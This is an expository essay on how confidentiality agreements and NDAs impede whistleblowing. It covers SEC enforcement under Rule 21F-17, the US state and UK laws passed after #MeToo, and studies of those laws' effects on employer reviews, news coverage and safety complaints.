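Read literally, the old statement required an employee who had reported a fraud to KBR to get permission from KBR's lawyers before reporting it to anyone else. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from reporting, or of any attempt by KBR to enforce it. It found that the wording alone broke the rule, and fined the company $130,000. KBR also agreed to try to contact its American employees who had signed the statement since August 2011 and tell them that they did not need this permission.

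The new wording is fairly good by the standards in the previous section. It names the SEC, the Justice Department, Congress and agencies' inspectors general, and makes clear that the list is not complete. It also covers "possible" violations, so a witness does not have to be sure. But it does not mention documents or awards, and it would not cover a danger that broke no law.

### People who could answer but not volunteer

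D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm that runs hedge funds, used broader wording. From 2011 to 2019, its employment contracts treated as confidential any information gained at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders learned it. That would cover nearly all evidence of wrongdoing. Employees could disclose such information if a law or regulator required it, but the contracts made no exception for contacting a regulator on their own initiative.

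D. E. Shaw knew about the problem. The SEC brought ten cases under the rule between the end of June 2016 and January 2017, and in March 2017 the firm responded by emailing all staff that nothing in any contract stopped them from going to regulators and that they did not have to tell the firm. It put similar language in its policies and had employees acknowledge some of those policies every year. However, it did not change its employment contracts until April 2019, or the release that some departing employees signed until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. Meanwhile, exit letters for some investment staff repeated the old ban. The firm paid $10 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023).

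In this case, unlike in most of the others, the SEC knew of one former employee whom the contract and release had at first discouraged from talking to its staff. The SEC did not publish the date, so it is unclear whether the employee had seen the email. It is also unclear what the employee knew or how long the delay lasted.

Between March 2020 and July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release covered the settlement, the facts behind it and everything about the account. It allowed clients to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact the agency themselves. Many of the whistleblower settlements Moberly read had the same restriction. PLANADVISER reports that 362 clients signed, for settlements of up to $165,000. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating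 Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) announced the largest penalty the agency had yet imposed for impeding reports.

A client with a complaint against a broker may be the first to notice a practice that also harms other clients. As with the Firestone tyre settlements, the firm can compensate each client separately without any of them learning about the others.

### Declarations that nobody has complained

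About 400 people leaving D. E. Shaw signed a release declaring that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency. In return they received deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Anyone who had already gone to the SEC had to lie or give up the money, although the release did not forbid future reports. Employees who knew about the declaration in advance had a reason not to report while they still worked there. The property firm CBRE used a similar declaration and paid $375,000 in September 2023. The employment law firm Littler describes both cases.

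The case of Two Sigma, another hedge fund manager, comes closest to combining such a clause with a hidden hazard. The firm trades using computer models. By March 2019 its employees had recognised weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, including poor controls over who could change the models, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and in January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

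Most of that penalty was for leaving the models unfixed. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had violated the whistleblower rule by making departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. It did not give a separate figure for this violation. It also did not find that the declaration had helped keep the flaws hidden, so the case shows only that a firm with a serious internal problem was also using an illegal clause.

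### Award waivers

The SEC also enforces the rule against award waivers, which let employees report but make them give up any reward. On one day in September 2024, it settled with seven companies over such waivers, including Acadia Healthcare, the credit bureau TransUnion and the software company AppFolio. As Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* explains, the contracts expressly allowed people to file charges with government agencies, but the SEC decided that this did not make up for the waiver. In two of the cases, it also objected to confidentiality clauses in agreements with consultants.

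Waiving the right to a whistleblower award can stop a report that the contract allows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a departing accountant knows of a fraud. Reporting it would cost the accountant $25,000 in legal advice and lost job prospects, and a clear conscience is worth $5,000 to them. The SEC would probably fine the company $2 million, and a 20% award would be $400,000. A one-in-ten chance of receiving it is worth $40,000 on average, so reporting is worthwhile. If the accountant signs the waiver, reporting still costs $25,000 but brings only the $5,000 benefit, so they stay silent.

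Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, used a waiver of this kind until 2024. Its separation agreements allowed people to contact the SEC but said they were "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits". About 148 people signed between July 2020 and June 2024, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, who would be well placed to notice fraud. The company started to remove the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some of its templates. The SEC imposed a $148,000 penalty in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) but did not order the company to tell the people who had signed that they could still claim an award.

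### Fewer cases and smaller penalties

| Company | Date | Main problem | Known signers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | April 2015 | Permission needed to discuss interviews | Not published | $130,000 |
| CBRE | September 2023 | Declaration of no complaints | Not published | $375,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | September 2023 | Broad ban; declaration of no complaints | About 400 for the release | $10 million |
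| J.P. Morgan Securities | January 2024 | Clients could not volunteer information | 362 | $18 million |
| Seven companies | September 2024 | Award waivers | Varies | $19,500 to about $1.4 million each |
| Two Sigma | January 2025 | Declaration of no complaints | Not published | $90 million, mostly for other violations |
| Foot Locker | May 2026 | Award waiver | About 148 | $148,000 |

J.P. Morgan Securities paid about $50,000 in penalties for each client who signed, D. E. Shaw about $25,000 for each release, and Foot Locker $1,000 for each agreement. The comparison is rough because D. E. Shaw's penalty also covered its employment contracts and Foot Locker's agreements left people free to contact the SEC. The seven companies in the 2024 sweep are a closer match for Foot Locker, and they paid just over $3 million in total.

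The SEC also brings these cases much less often than it used to. By November 2024 it had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reports, including 11 in the 2024 fiscal year, the most in any year, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) says the Foot Locker case was the first such action since January 2025 and the first under the current chair, Paul Atkins. The new head of enforcement, David Woodcock, has endorsed "quality over quantity", according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

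Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) reads the case instead as a sign that the SEC still "over-enforces" basic rules like this one, even though it is paying fewer awards and pursuing fewer cases overall. One case in sixteen months, with a penalty of $1,000 a contract, looks more like a reminder than over-enforcement. A $1,000 penalty would not deter a company that could save $300,000 by keeping an engineer quiet, like the scooter maker in the earlier example, though the legal bills and publicity might. The fall in awards matters too, because people have less reason to report if they expect the SEC to reject their claims.

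Four days before the Foot Locker order, the SEC repealed a speech restriction of its own. For more than 50 years, it had required anyone who settled with it to promise never to deny its allegations in public, a policy critics called the "gag rule". The SEC said such denials might do little harm to the public interest, and that the policy might have made the agency appear to be trying to avoid criticism. It also said it would not try to reopen old settlements if people broke the promise. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings and is free to dispute them.

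Because of the old policy, the public seldom heard the other side of a settled case, which makes these orders harder to judge. The policy did not stop anyone from reporting a danger to a regulator.

### Similar rules at other agencies

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, adopted a parallel rule in 2017. It first used the rule in June 2024, against the commodities trader Trafigura, whose employment and separation agreements barred staff from sharing company information with outsiders and made no exception for regulators. The CFTC said the agreements had impeded people from speaking voluntarily to its investigators. Trafigura paid $55 million in the case, which also covered market manipulation and trading on misappropriated information.

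Since 2015, Congress has also used its budget laws to bar agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Regulations from 2017 also require contractors to tell current employees that any such restrictions in older agreements no longer apply. The ban applies in every industry that sells to the government, but it covers only waste, fraud and abuse connected with a government contract. A contractor's employee who found a danger to the public that involved none of these could not rely on it.

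Other agencies have weaker tools. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration will not close a retaliation case if the settlement restricts reports to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has declared that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable, but it has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17 that would let it penalise their use.

FTC officials told the GAO that some people had refused to talk to the agency, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. They said others had talked only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The officials did not say how often this happened, and they have an interest in describing NDAs as an obstacle. Still, their account is more direct evidence that NDAs keep information from regulators than almost anything in the SEC's orders.

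### What the record proves

The cases show that these clauses were ordinary. The companies include banks, hedge funds, a hospital operator and a shoe shop, and most could afford good lawyers. The SEC chose which companies to pursue, so its cases cannot show what share of all contracts broke the rule. Moberly's audit of whistleblower settlements, which all predate the SEC's first case, is better for estimating that share.

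They also show that companies rewrote their contracts after the SEC intervened. In the 2024 sweep, for example, each company changed its agreements and told affected employees about their rights, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. Some evidence suggests that companies the SEC had not charged also responded. D. E. Shaw sent its 2017 email because of cases against other firms, and Foot Locker began removing its waiver two months after the J.P. Morgan settlement, although the SEC did not say why. Both companies left some of the old wording in use, which suggests that finding every old template is harder than announcing a new policy.

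Nobody seems to have published a study of how companies in general responded. Such a study should be possible, because listed companies have to file many of their senior executives' contracts publicly with the SEC. A researcher could compare the wording before and after April 2015, or check whether companies changed their contracts faster when the SEC had just charged a competitor. Executives' contracts may differ from those of ordinary staff, but the results would still be better evidence than a few examples.

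It is much harder to tell whether the rule has produced more reports. The SEC received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in the 2012 fiscal year, 3,600 in 2014, 4,200 in 2016, 12,200 in 2021 and 25,000 in 2024. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Without those two, the total was about 11,000, lower than in 2021, although some people may have sent large numbers of tips in earlier years too.

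The timing of the increases in tips does not fit the enforcement record well either. After the ten cases in 2016 and early 2017, tips rose only about 6% in fiscal year 2017. The largest percentage increase came in 2021, when tips rose 77% although the SEC was bringing very few cases under the rule. This does not prove that the rule failed, because companies may take years to change their contracts and employees may take longer to notice.

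Many other things affect the number of tips. Large awards, such as the $279 million the SEC paid one whistleblower in 2023, attract publicity. Booms in cryptocurrency and online trading create more frauds to report. Many tips come from investors and other outsiders who never signed a confidentiality agreement. A rule that made companies more honest could also reduce tips, because employees would have less to report.

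The SEC could run a better test with information it already has. KBR and D. E. Shaw both agreed to contact people who had signed the old wording, so the agency could check whether tips about those companies then rose relative to tips about similar companies. The number of tips about any one company would be small, but the SEC could combine dozens of cases. It has not published such an analysis.

### Does the rule just punish bad drafting?

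Since the first case, defence lawyers have objected that the SEC fines companies for wording that harmed nobody. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* argued that the action against KBR "appears unwarranted on the facts". KBR had used its confidentiality form since long before Dodd-Frank, and companies have good reasons to keep internal investigations confidential, such as stopping witnesses from comparing stories. WilmerHale also thought the order left companies unsure how they could tell staff to protect confidential information.

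This objection is stronger. The rule's text gives only one example of impeding, which is enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and KBR had done neither. Some of the clauses may also have got into contracts by accident. In discrimination cases, employers can lawfully ask departing staff to give up any money from a future government claim as long as they remain free to file one. Foot Locker's waiver mentioned the discrimination agency and the SEC in the same sentence, so its lawyers may have extended a standard term to an agency with different rules. By November 2024 the SEC had also brought only five cases over retaliation, which harms whistleblowers more obviously but is far harder to prove than the wording of a contract.

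When it announced the KBR case, the SEC (2015) answered that a blanket ban on discussing an interview "has a potential chilling effect". People silenced by a clause do not call the SEC to say so, and the agency can therefore hardly ever prove that a clause has silenced anyone. It knew about D. E. Shaw's former employee only because the clause had not kept that person quiet for good. If the SEC had to show that someone had kept quiet, it could act mostly against clauses that had failed to silence people. The research on noncompetes also gives the SEC good reason to think that people obey terms a court would not enforce.

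WilmerHale's practical worry has proved manageable. KBR kept its ban on discussing interviews and added two sentences about reports to the government, so witnesses still could not compare stories with colleagues or talk to a newspaper. Because a company can comply by adding two sentences, the rule needs little proof of harm to justify it.

That argument supports the rule better than it supports the larger penalties. A modest fine and letters to everyone who signed would correct most drafting mistakes. A penalty of $10 million or $18 million needs a further reason, such as D. E. Shaw's six years of using a release that its own email contradicted. Other critics think even these penalties are too low. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* argues that each contract should count as a separate violation, with a fine of at least $510,962. D. E. Shaw's 400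 releases would then have brought a fine of about $204 million. Companies would notice a fine that large, but it would be hard to defend for a clause that may have delayed one known report.

Courts have said very little about Rule 21F-17 because nearly every company has settled. One exception was Collector's Coffee, a memorabilia business that the SEC sued for offering to return investors' money if they promised not to contact regulators. In 2021 a federal court in New York rejected the company's argument that the SEC had no power to make the rule. But the case involved a deliberate attempt to buy silence from people who had accused the company of fraud, and it did not settle whether an unused sentence in a template is an "action to impede". A company would now have a better chance of winning on that point, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's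 reading of an ambiguous statute. However, few companies have much reason to fight the SEC when settling costs $1,000 a contract.

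## The laws passed after #MeToo and their effect on settlements

The SEC's rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. The laws that American states began passing in 2018 mostly let people talk to anyone, including reporters and possible future victims, but nearly all of them concern harassment and discrimination.

The film producer Harvey Weinstein's settlements prompted the laws passed after #MeToo. In 1998 an assistant, Zelda Perkins, signed a £125,000 settlement after hearing from a colleague who said Weinstein had tried to rape her. As Engstrom and colleagues recount, Perkins needed the company's consent to see a doctor about what had happened, the doctor had to sign an NDA too, and she could not keep a copy of the contract. In 2015 Ambra Battilana Gutierrez, who had accused Weinstein of sexual assault, accepted $1 million to stay silent and gave up her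 phone and email passwords. Juries later convicted Weinstein of assaults he committed after Perkins signed. The *New York Times* and the *New Yorker* exposed the settlements in late 2017, and by August 2024 sixteen states had passed laws on such settlements.

### Four design choices

The laws differ mainly in whether they cover contracts signed before or after a dispute begins, what conduct they cover, what an employer risks by breaking them, and whether the victim may choose secrecy.

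| Law | Contracts covered | Conduct covered | Consequence | Can the victim agree to secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, STAND Act (2018) | Settlements after a lawsuit or agency complaint | Sexual assault, sexual harassment, sex discrimination | Void | Only about their identity |
| California, Silenced No More Act (2021) | The same, plus job and separation agreements | All workplace discrimination and harassment; any unlawful workplace act in job and separation agreements | Void, and illegal to require | Only about their identity |
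| New Jersey (2019) | Before and after a dispute | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation | Unenforceable against the employee; legal costs | Yes, but they can change their mind |
| Illinois (2019) | Before and after, with looser rules for settlements | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation; since 2026, breaches of other employment laws | Void; legal costs | Yes, in a settlement |
| New York (2018, widened 2019) | Mainly settlements | Discrimination and harassment | Void | Yes |
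| Washington (2022) | Before and after | Discrimination, harassment, wage violations and some other conduct | Void; at least $10,000 in damages | No |
| Federal Speak Out Act (2022) | Only before a dispute | Sexual harassment and assault | Unenforceable | Yes, once a dispute has begun |

The Speak Out Act helps someone who signs a broad NDA on the first day of a job and whose boss harasses them a year later. It would not have helped Perkins or Gutierrez, because they signed after the events they agreed to keep secret. The STAND Act applies only once the victim has sued or complained to an agency, so a company can still buy silence from someone whose lawyer has only sent a letter.

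Employers have little reason to leave out a clause if the only consequence is that it is void, as in Macktal's case. Some states go further. Washington makes it illegal even to ask for such a clause. Since 2023, an employee's release of claims has been unenforceable in New York if the agreement requires the employee to pay damages or forfeit money for talking, or to declare that they suffered no discrimination. The employer then loses the release it paid for, as Brown & Root did.

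Some employers' lawyers in New Jersey told Gough that they were replacing NDAs with nondisparagement clauses. The state's Supreme Court later held, in *Savage v. Township of Neptune* (2024), that New Jersey's law covers those clauses too if they conceal the details of a discrimination claim. The case involved a former police sergeant who gave a television interview after settling.

Engstrom and colleagues call laws like New York's, which let victims choose confidentiality, "phantom reforms". An employer can refuse to pay anyone who does not "prefer" confidentiality, and Gutierrez's agreement was a choice in the same sense. Illinois requires written evidence of the preference, and gives employees 21 days to consider the agreement and seven to revoke it. New Jersey's approach seems better. The employee may speak or stay silent, while the employer remains bound to confidentiality unless the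 employee publicly identifies it. Victims can keep their privacy without committing to permanent silence when they settle.

### The labour board's ruling

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise, applied limits on confidentiality beyond harassment cases. It held that an employer breaks federal law merely by offering employees, unionised or not, a severance agreement with broad confidentiality terms. But the ruling largely excluded supervisors, and the right it relied on mainly concerns pay and working conditions. A laid-off engineer therefore has more protection when warning colleagues about laboratory fumes than when warning customers about dangerous batteries.

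A federal appeals court upheld the order against the employer, a Michigan hospital, in 2024, but did not endorse the Board's broader rule. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance to employers on applying that rule. President Trump's appointees have held the Board's majority since January 2026, and Boards often overturn their predecessors' rulings, so the Board's decision is weak protection for anyone signing a severance agreement now.

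### Britain

Perkins broke her NDA in 2017 and began campaigning against such agreements in Britain. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to the country's main employment statute. According to the text in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025), the section voids any part of an agreement between an employer and a worker that would stop the worker from disclosing harassment or discrimination, or how the employer responded to it.

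Ministers can exempt some contracts, known as "excepted agreements". The UK government's *Non-disclosure agreements factsheet* says ministers would consult on the conditions for an exemption, on whom a worker could always tell, such as a doctor or lawyer, and on whether to cover agency workers and the self-employed. Littler's *UK Employment Rights Bill* predicts that NDAs requested by workers will survive. If the conditions for those NDAs are loose, Britain's law could end up more like New York's than California's.

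The consultation closed in July 2026, and Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gave September 2027 as the starting date. On 24 November 2026 the government brought this forward to January 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026). The announcement gives no exact day, does not define excepted agreements, and mentions only harassment, although the act also covers discrimination.

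Since October 2025, NDAs signed in England and Wales have not been able to stop crime victims from going to the police or seeking support (Meyer, Fuller and Larter, 2025, *Restriction on non-disclosure agreements under s17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act*). BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* reports that a further act became law in April 2026. Once it takes effect, victims will be able to tell anyone about the crime, including journalists.

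| British measure | Start |
|---|---|
| Crime victims may tell the police and certain others despite an NDA | 1 October 2025 |
| Whistleblower law expressly covers reports of sexual harassment | 6 April 2026 |
| Crime victims may tell anyone despite an NDA | January 2027 |
| Clauses hiding workplace harassment become void in new agreements | January 2027 |

### Will defendants still settle?

The main objection to these laws is that they stop victims from selling their silence. Gloria Allred, who has represented many women in harassment cases, says defendants often refuse to settle without confidentiality. Mike Delikat, a defence lawyer, told *Wired* that there is "really no middle ground" between silence and no payment. But the earlier example from *Hush money* suggests that without secrecy the defendant would pay less and still have good reason to settle.

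Critics also disagree about how the number of lawsuits would change. Some expect many more, because disputes that used to end quietly would go to court and public settlements would encourage copycat claims. Others expect fewer, because victims can no longer count on privacy.

Until recently there was little evidence on whether laws limiting confidentiality discourage settlements. Early studies of Florida's public-hazard law found no sign that it did, but they only compared the trend in lawsuits before and after the law. Blair Bullock and Joni Hersch found that New Mexico's law led to more lawsuits and fewer settlements. But New Mexico is a small state, and one of their three sources contained just four employment disputes from there in 2019.

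Engstrom and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles between January 2018 and July 2022. They used software to classify each case from the first page of the complaint. They found 4,483 cases of the kind the STAND Act covers, 11,600 cases about other discrimination or harassment (based on race or age, for example), and 14,265 other employment cases, such as wage disputes.

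The STAND Act took effect in January 2019 and changed the rules only for sex discrimination and harassment cases, so other cases suggest what would have happened without it. The difference-in-differences method compares the change in covered cases with the change in the others. From 2018 to 2019, for example, filings of covered cases fell by about 4%, while filings of other discrimination cases rose by about 5%. The law's estimated effect is the gap between those changes, a fall of about 8% after rounding.

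| Measure | Covered cases, 2018 to 2019 | Effect, compared with other discrimination cases | Effect, compared with other employment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed per month | About 90, down 4% | −8% | −12% |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40.4% to 48.0% | +0.5 points | +5.4 points |
| Docket entries in the first 18 months | 43.5 to 33.5 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

Only two of these six estimates are statistically significant: the 5.4-point rise in long cases and, by a looser standard, the 12% fall in filings.

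The predicted flood of lawsuits clearly did not arrive, but the study is less reassuring about whether the law deterred victims from suing. Given the margin of error, the estimated 8% fall in filings is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 8%. It is also hard to say whether a fall would be bad, because some victims may have given up while others may have settled before filing, when the company could still pay for their silence. Scott Moss's *Illuminating Secrecy* predicted in 2007 that a ban like this one would cause a rush to settle just before filing. Court records can't distinguish a victim who settled early from one who never came forward. Engstrom and colleagues add that #MeToo may have led some women to sue in 2018 who would otherwise have waited a year, which would make 2019 filings look low whatever the law's effect.

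The evidence on how long cases lasted and how hard people fought them is weaker. Difference-in-differences assumes that the groups would have followed similar trends without the law. This looks reasonable for filings, but long cases were already becoming more common among the covered cases during 2018, relative to both comparison groups. If that trend continued, the law may not have lengthened cases. Docket activity in the covered cases had been falling relative to the comparison groups, so the law could have led people to fight harder without a visible effect in the estimates. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) mentions the small drop in docket entries as one of the findings, but the estimate is also consistent with no change.

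The pandemic also closed the Los Angeles courts in March 2020, less than 18 months after every 2019 case and about a third of the 2018 cases were filed. The closures may have affected all employment cases about equally, in which case the comparison is still valid, but nobody can check this.

Engstrom and colleagues had only six months of data on the Silenced No More Act. Filings of newly covered cases fell by 2% relative to cases the STAND Act already covered and rose by about 9% relative to other employment cases, but neither estimate is statistically significant. (One of the article's charts shows the 9% rise as a fall, but the underlying numbers show a rise.)

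### What victims were paid

Court dockets seldom show what a defendant paid, so Engstrom and colleagues also interviewed 22 lawyers, 17 of them in Los Angeles. Nine lawyers for plaintiffs and six for employers said the STAND Act had not reduced settlements. One other defence lawyer thought it had in "maybe 10%" of cases.

This is probably the best evidence on the question, but it isn't strong. The researchers approached 87 lawyers, and only about a quarter agreed to talk. Several thought settlements had grown, mainly because of #MeToo and larger jury verdicts. If these were pushing payments up, lawyers could easily have missed a modest reduction caused by the ban on secrecy. But employers' lawyers had no obvious reason to play down harm from a law that restricts their clients, and nearly all of them agreed with the employees' lawyers.

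The lawyers also described clients' relief at not having to guard a secret for life, which the article calls a "liberation effect". The researchers did not interview the victims, but Perkins, Gutierrez and other women who signed NDAs with Weinstein have described the silence as a lasting harm in itself.

### Why so little changed

Evasion is one possible reason. Seven of the interviews suggested that parties were still signing forbidden clauses. The noncompete research suggests that some clients will obey such a clause, though one plaintiffs' lawyer saw little harm in signing one because it "would be void anyway". Other lawyers had seen parties declare that another state's law governed the settlement, which Engstrom and colleagues think is legally mistaken. They found no evidence of widespread disobedience, but lawyers who break the law have good reason not to tell researchers.

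The act may also have encouraged some victims to sue and deterred others, so that the two effects cancelled out. Or defendants may never have valued secrecy as much as their lawyers claimed. A trial is expensive and public, so settling without secrecy is still better for them.

The most important explanation for other industries is that the STAND Act still allows defendants a good deal of secrecy. They can hide the settlement amount, which some lawyers say is defendants' main concern because it sets a price for the next claimant. By the time the act applies, the victim has often made the main allegations in a public complaint, so there is less to conceal. Victims can also keep their names confidential. A law that banned secrecy at every stage would take away much more, and the Los Angeles results don't show how it would affect settlements.

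These results also come from the courts of a single county, which has an unusually large entertainment industry. They exclude disputes that went straight to private arbitration.

A ban on confidentiality could affect settlements over product hazards differently. A settlement over a defective battery may hide thousands of other victims, rather than the few a harassment settlement may hide, so the manufacturer has more to gain from secrecy and might fight claims harder if it couldn't keep the settlement secret. But people whose scooters caught fire usually need privacy less than people who were sexually assaulted, so a ban would harm them less.

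### The dangers these laws miss

Most of these laws would do little to help the scooter engineer. The Speak Out Act, the STAND Act and the New York and New Jersey laws do not apply, because a test in which batteries catch fire is not harassment or discrimination.

California's Silenced No More Act goes further by requiring a nondisparagement clause in a job or separation agreement to state that employees can still discuss "unlawful acts in the workplace", including any conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. An engineer who believed that the company was illegally concealing a battery defect could try to rely on this, though the company might argue that selling a faulty battery is not an act in the workplace. If no rule covered the defect, the act would not help. Companies can still use nondisparagement clauses against criticism that these laws don't cover, and Meta has invoked one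 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, over her memoir.

Washington's law also covers conduct "against a clear mandate of public policy". Knowingly selling a dangerous product might qualify, even if no specific safety rule prohibits it, but an engineer would be taking a risk by assuming so. Since January 2026, Illinois's law has covered breaches of workplace safety law, which protects the workers who assemble the scooters but not the riders.

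Britain's new provision is no broader. The UK's *Contractual duties of confidentiality relating to harassment and discrimination impact assessment* says the government still supports NDAs for trade secrets and other confidential business information. An older British law, the Employment Rights Act 1996, is better for hazards. A worker's report can be a protected disclosure under the Act if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act voids any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. Reports to an employer or regulator qualify more easily than reports to a newspaper or to an engineer at another firm, which must meet stricter conditions.

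The UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* describes a change in April 2026 that added sexual harassment to the subjects on which whistleblowers are protected. American states began with harassment, and most have not extended their laws to physical danger. If those laws have brought more hazards to light, it is probably because workers who feel free to talk about harassment also talk more about other things. Researchers have looked for this effect in employer reviews, news coverage and injury records.

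## Natural experiments: speech and safety after the NDA laws

Between January 2019 and January 2020, laws narrowing NDAs took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois. They stop employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct but leave trade secrets protected. Most other states had no such law, so researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes the rules for some people but not for similar people elsewhere. Several teams have done so, and their studies are the strongest evidence on whether contracts keep information about danger from people who could act on it. The studies are weaker than real experiments because legislators chose where the rules changed, and did so during #MeToo and shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

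### How the comparison works

The simplest difference-in-differences study would compare employer reviews in states with and without a new law. But the three states also passed other reforms at about the same time, including harassment training and limits on forced arbitration, which may have improved workplaces. Researchers can account for this by adding a third comparison, between industries where many workers sign NDAs and industries where fewer do, because a law about NDAs should have a larger effect where more people have signed one.

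Suppose that average ratings, out of five stars, changed like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a law, many NDAs | 3.60 | 3.55 | −0.05 |
| State without a law, many NDAs | 3.60 | 3.62 | +0.02 |
| State with a law, few NDAs | 3.40 | 3.45 | +0.05 |
| State without a law, few NDAs | 3.40 | 3.41 | +0.01 |

In industries with many NDAs, ratings fell by 0.05 stars where a law passed and rose by 0.02 elsewhere, a difference of −0.07. That figure combines the effect of the NDA law with the effects of the training and other reforms. In industries with few NDAs, the same calculation gives +0.04, an estimate of the other reforms' effect. Subtracting it leaves a "triple difference" of −0.11.

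The triple difference is right only if everything else that changed in the states with a law affected both kinds of industry equally. A higher minimum wage, for example, pleases waiters more than bankers, who are more likely to have signed an NDA. The method would then count some of the waiters' added satisfaction as an effect of the NDA law. The estimated fall can also be larger than any fall visible in the reviews, as it is here.

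### Employer reviews

Sockin and colleagues used this method on millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. They took the share of workers with NDAs in each industry from the Payscale survey, where it ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

In the version published in 2026, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute. Workers wrote about 8% more in the "Cons" section and no more in the "Pros" section. In their 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues reported slightly smaller changes in ratings and harassment mentions, of 5% and 22%. They also found that one-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Only 1.9% of reviews contained words connected with harassment to begin with, so a 22% rise means about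 four more such reviews in every thousand.

People who left negative reviews also became 23% less likely to hide their job title. This is good evidence that fear had been holding reviewers back, since workers who had only become angrier would have no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves. In late 2018, Glassdoor changed its form on some platforms, which made it harder to hide a title. But the change affected states with and without a law, and industries with many and few NDAs, so its effect should largely cancel out.

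The direction of the effect on ratings is more certain than its size. The draft's 5% figure compares an industry where 60% of workers have NDAs with a hypothetical one where none do, but the share was at least 41% in every industry in the data. The draft's estimate implies a gap of about 0.08 stars, or 2%, between the industries with the highest and lowest shares. In a simpler comparison of high-NDA industries in the three states with the same industries elsewhere, ratings fell by 1.2%.

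The triple difference is larger partly because ratings in low-NDA industries rose in the three states after the laws. All three states raised their minimum wage at about the same time, which may partly explain the rise. Sockin and colleagues added average earnings to their calculations and the result barely changed, so wages probably do not explain most of it.

Lower ratings could also mean that workplaces had become worse. Sockin and colleagues could not observe when wrongdoing took place, but they give good reasons to think people were describing old experiences more freely. Workers can post about something from years ago, and California's law covered NDAs signed before it passed. Employers also have less reason to tolerate misconduct when they can no longer hide it.

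Glassdoor is an unusual place to look for the effect of a contract, because its reviewers are anonymous. They still face some risk, as companies have gone to court more than 100 times to find out who wrote a review. Sockin and colleagues quote advice from a trade publication for personnel managers to send the reviewer "a strong letter" about their confidentiality obligations. People who would have to speak under their own names have more to fear from an NDA, so a law restricting NDAs could matter more to them.

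### Corporate news

A reporter can check a worker's account and bring it to people who never read employer reviews. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, counted business-press articles about listed companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared companies headquartered in California, New Jersey and Illinois with those based elsewhere.

Coverage of the companies in the three states increased relative to coverage of the other companies. The extra articles were about subjects such as lawsuits, crime and social responsibility, while coverage of earnings, dividends and other financial matters did not change. Negative articles became more common, but positive ones did not. This pattern fits the laws well, because they freed workers to discuss misconduct but not business secrets.

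Holstead and colleagues also searched the articles for signs that a reporter had talked to employees or anonymous sources. Such articles became more common too, especially in legal news. Share prices reacted more strongly than before to articles about the affected companies, particularly negative ones, which suggests that investors were learning something new.

The data begin only a year before California's law, so it is hard to check whether coverage in the three states was already changing differently from coverage elsewhere. California is also home to many of the largest technology companies, which faced growing political and legal trouble in these years. Holstead and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and quarter, which controls for trouble that affected a whole industry but not for trouble that mainly affected its largest Californian companies. The increase in non-financial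 news came only from companies that already attracted a lot of press attention, and either the laws or this trouble could explain that.

Using headquarters also misclassifies many workers. A company based in Seattle with thousands of staff in California counts as unaffected. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

### Complaints and injuries

Reviews and news stories don't remove a hazard by themselves, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect a workplace after a complaint and fine the employer. In their 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues estimated that complaint-driven OSHA inspections rose by 43% in an industry with average NDA use, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The rise also came a year after the laws took effect, which for California and New Jersey was 2020, when COVID-19 gave workers many new reasons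 to complain.

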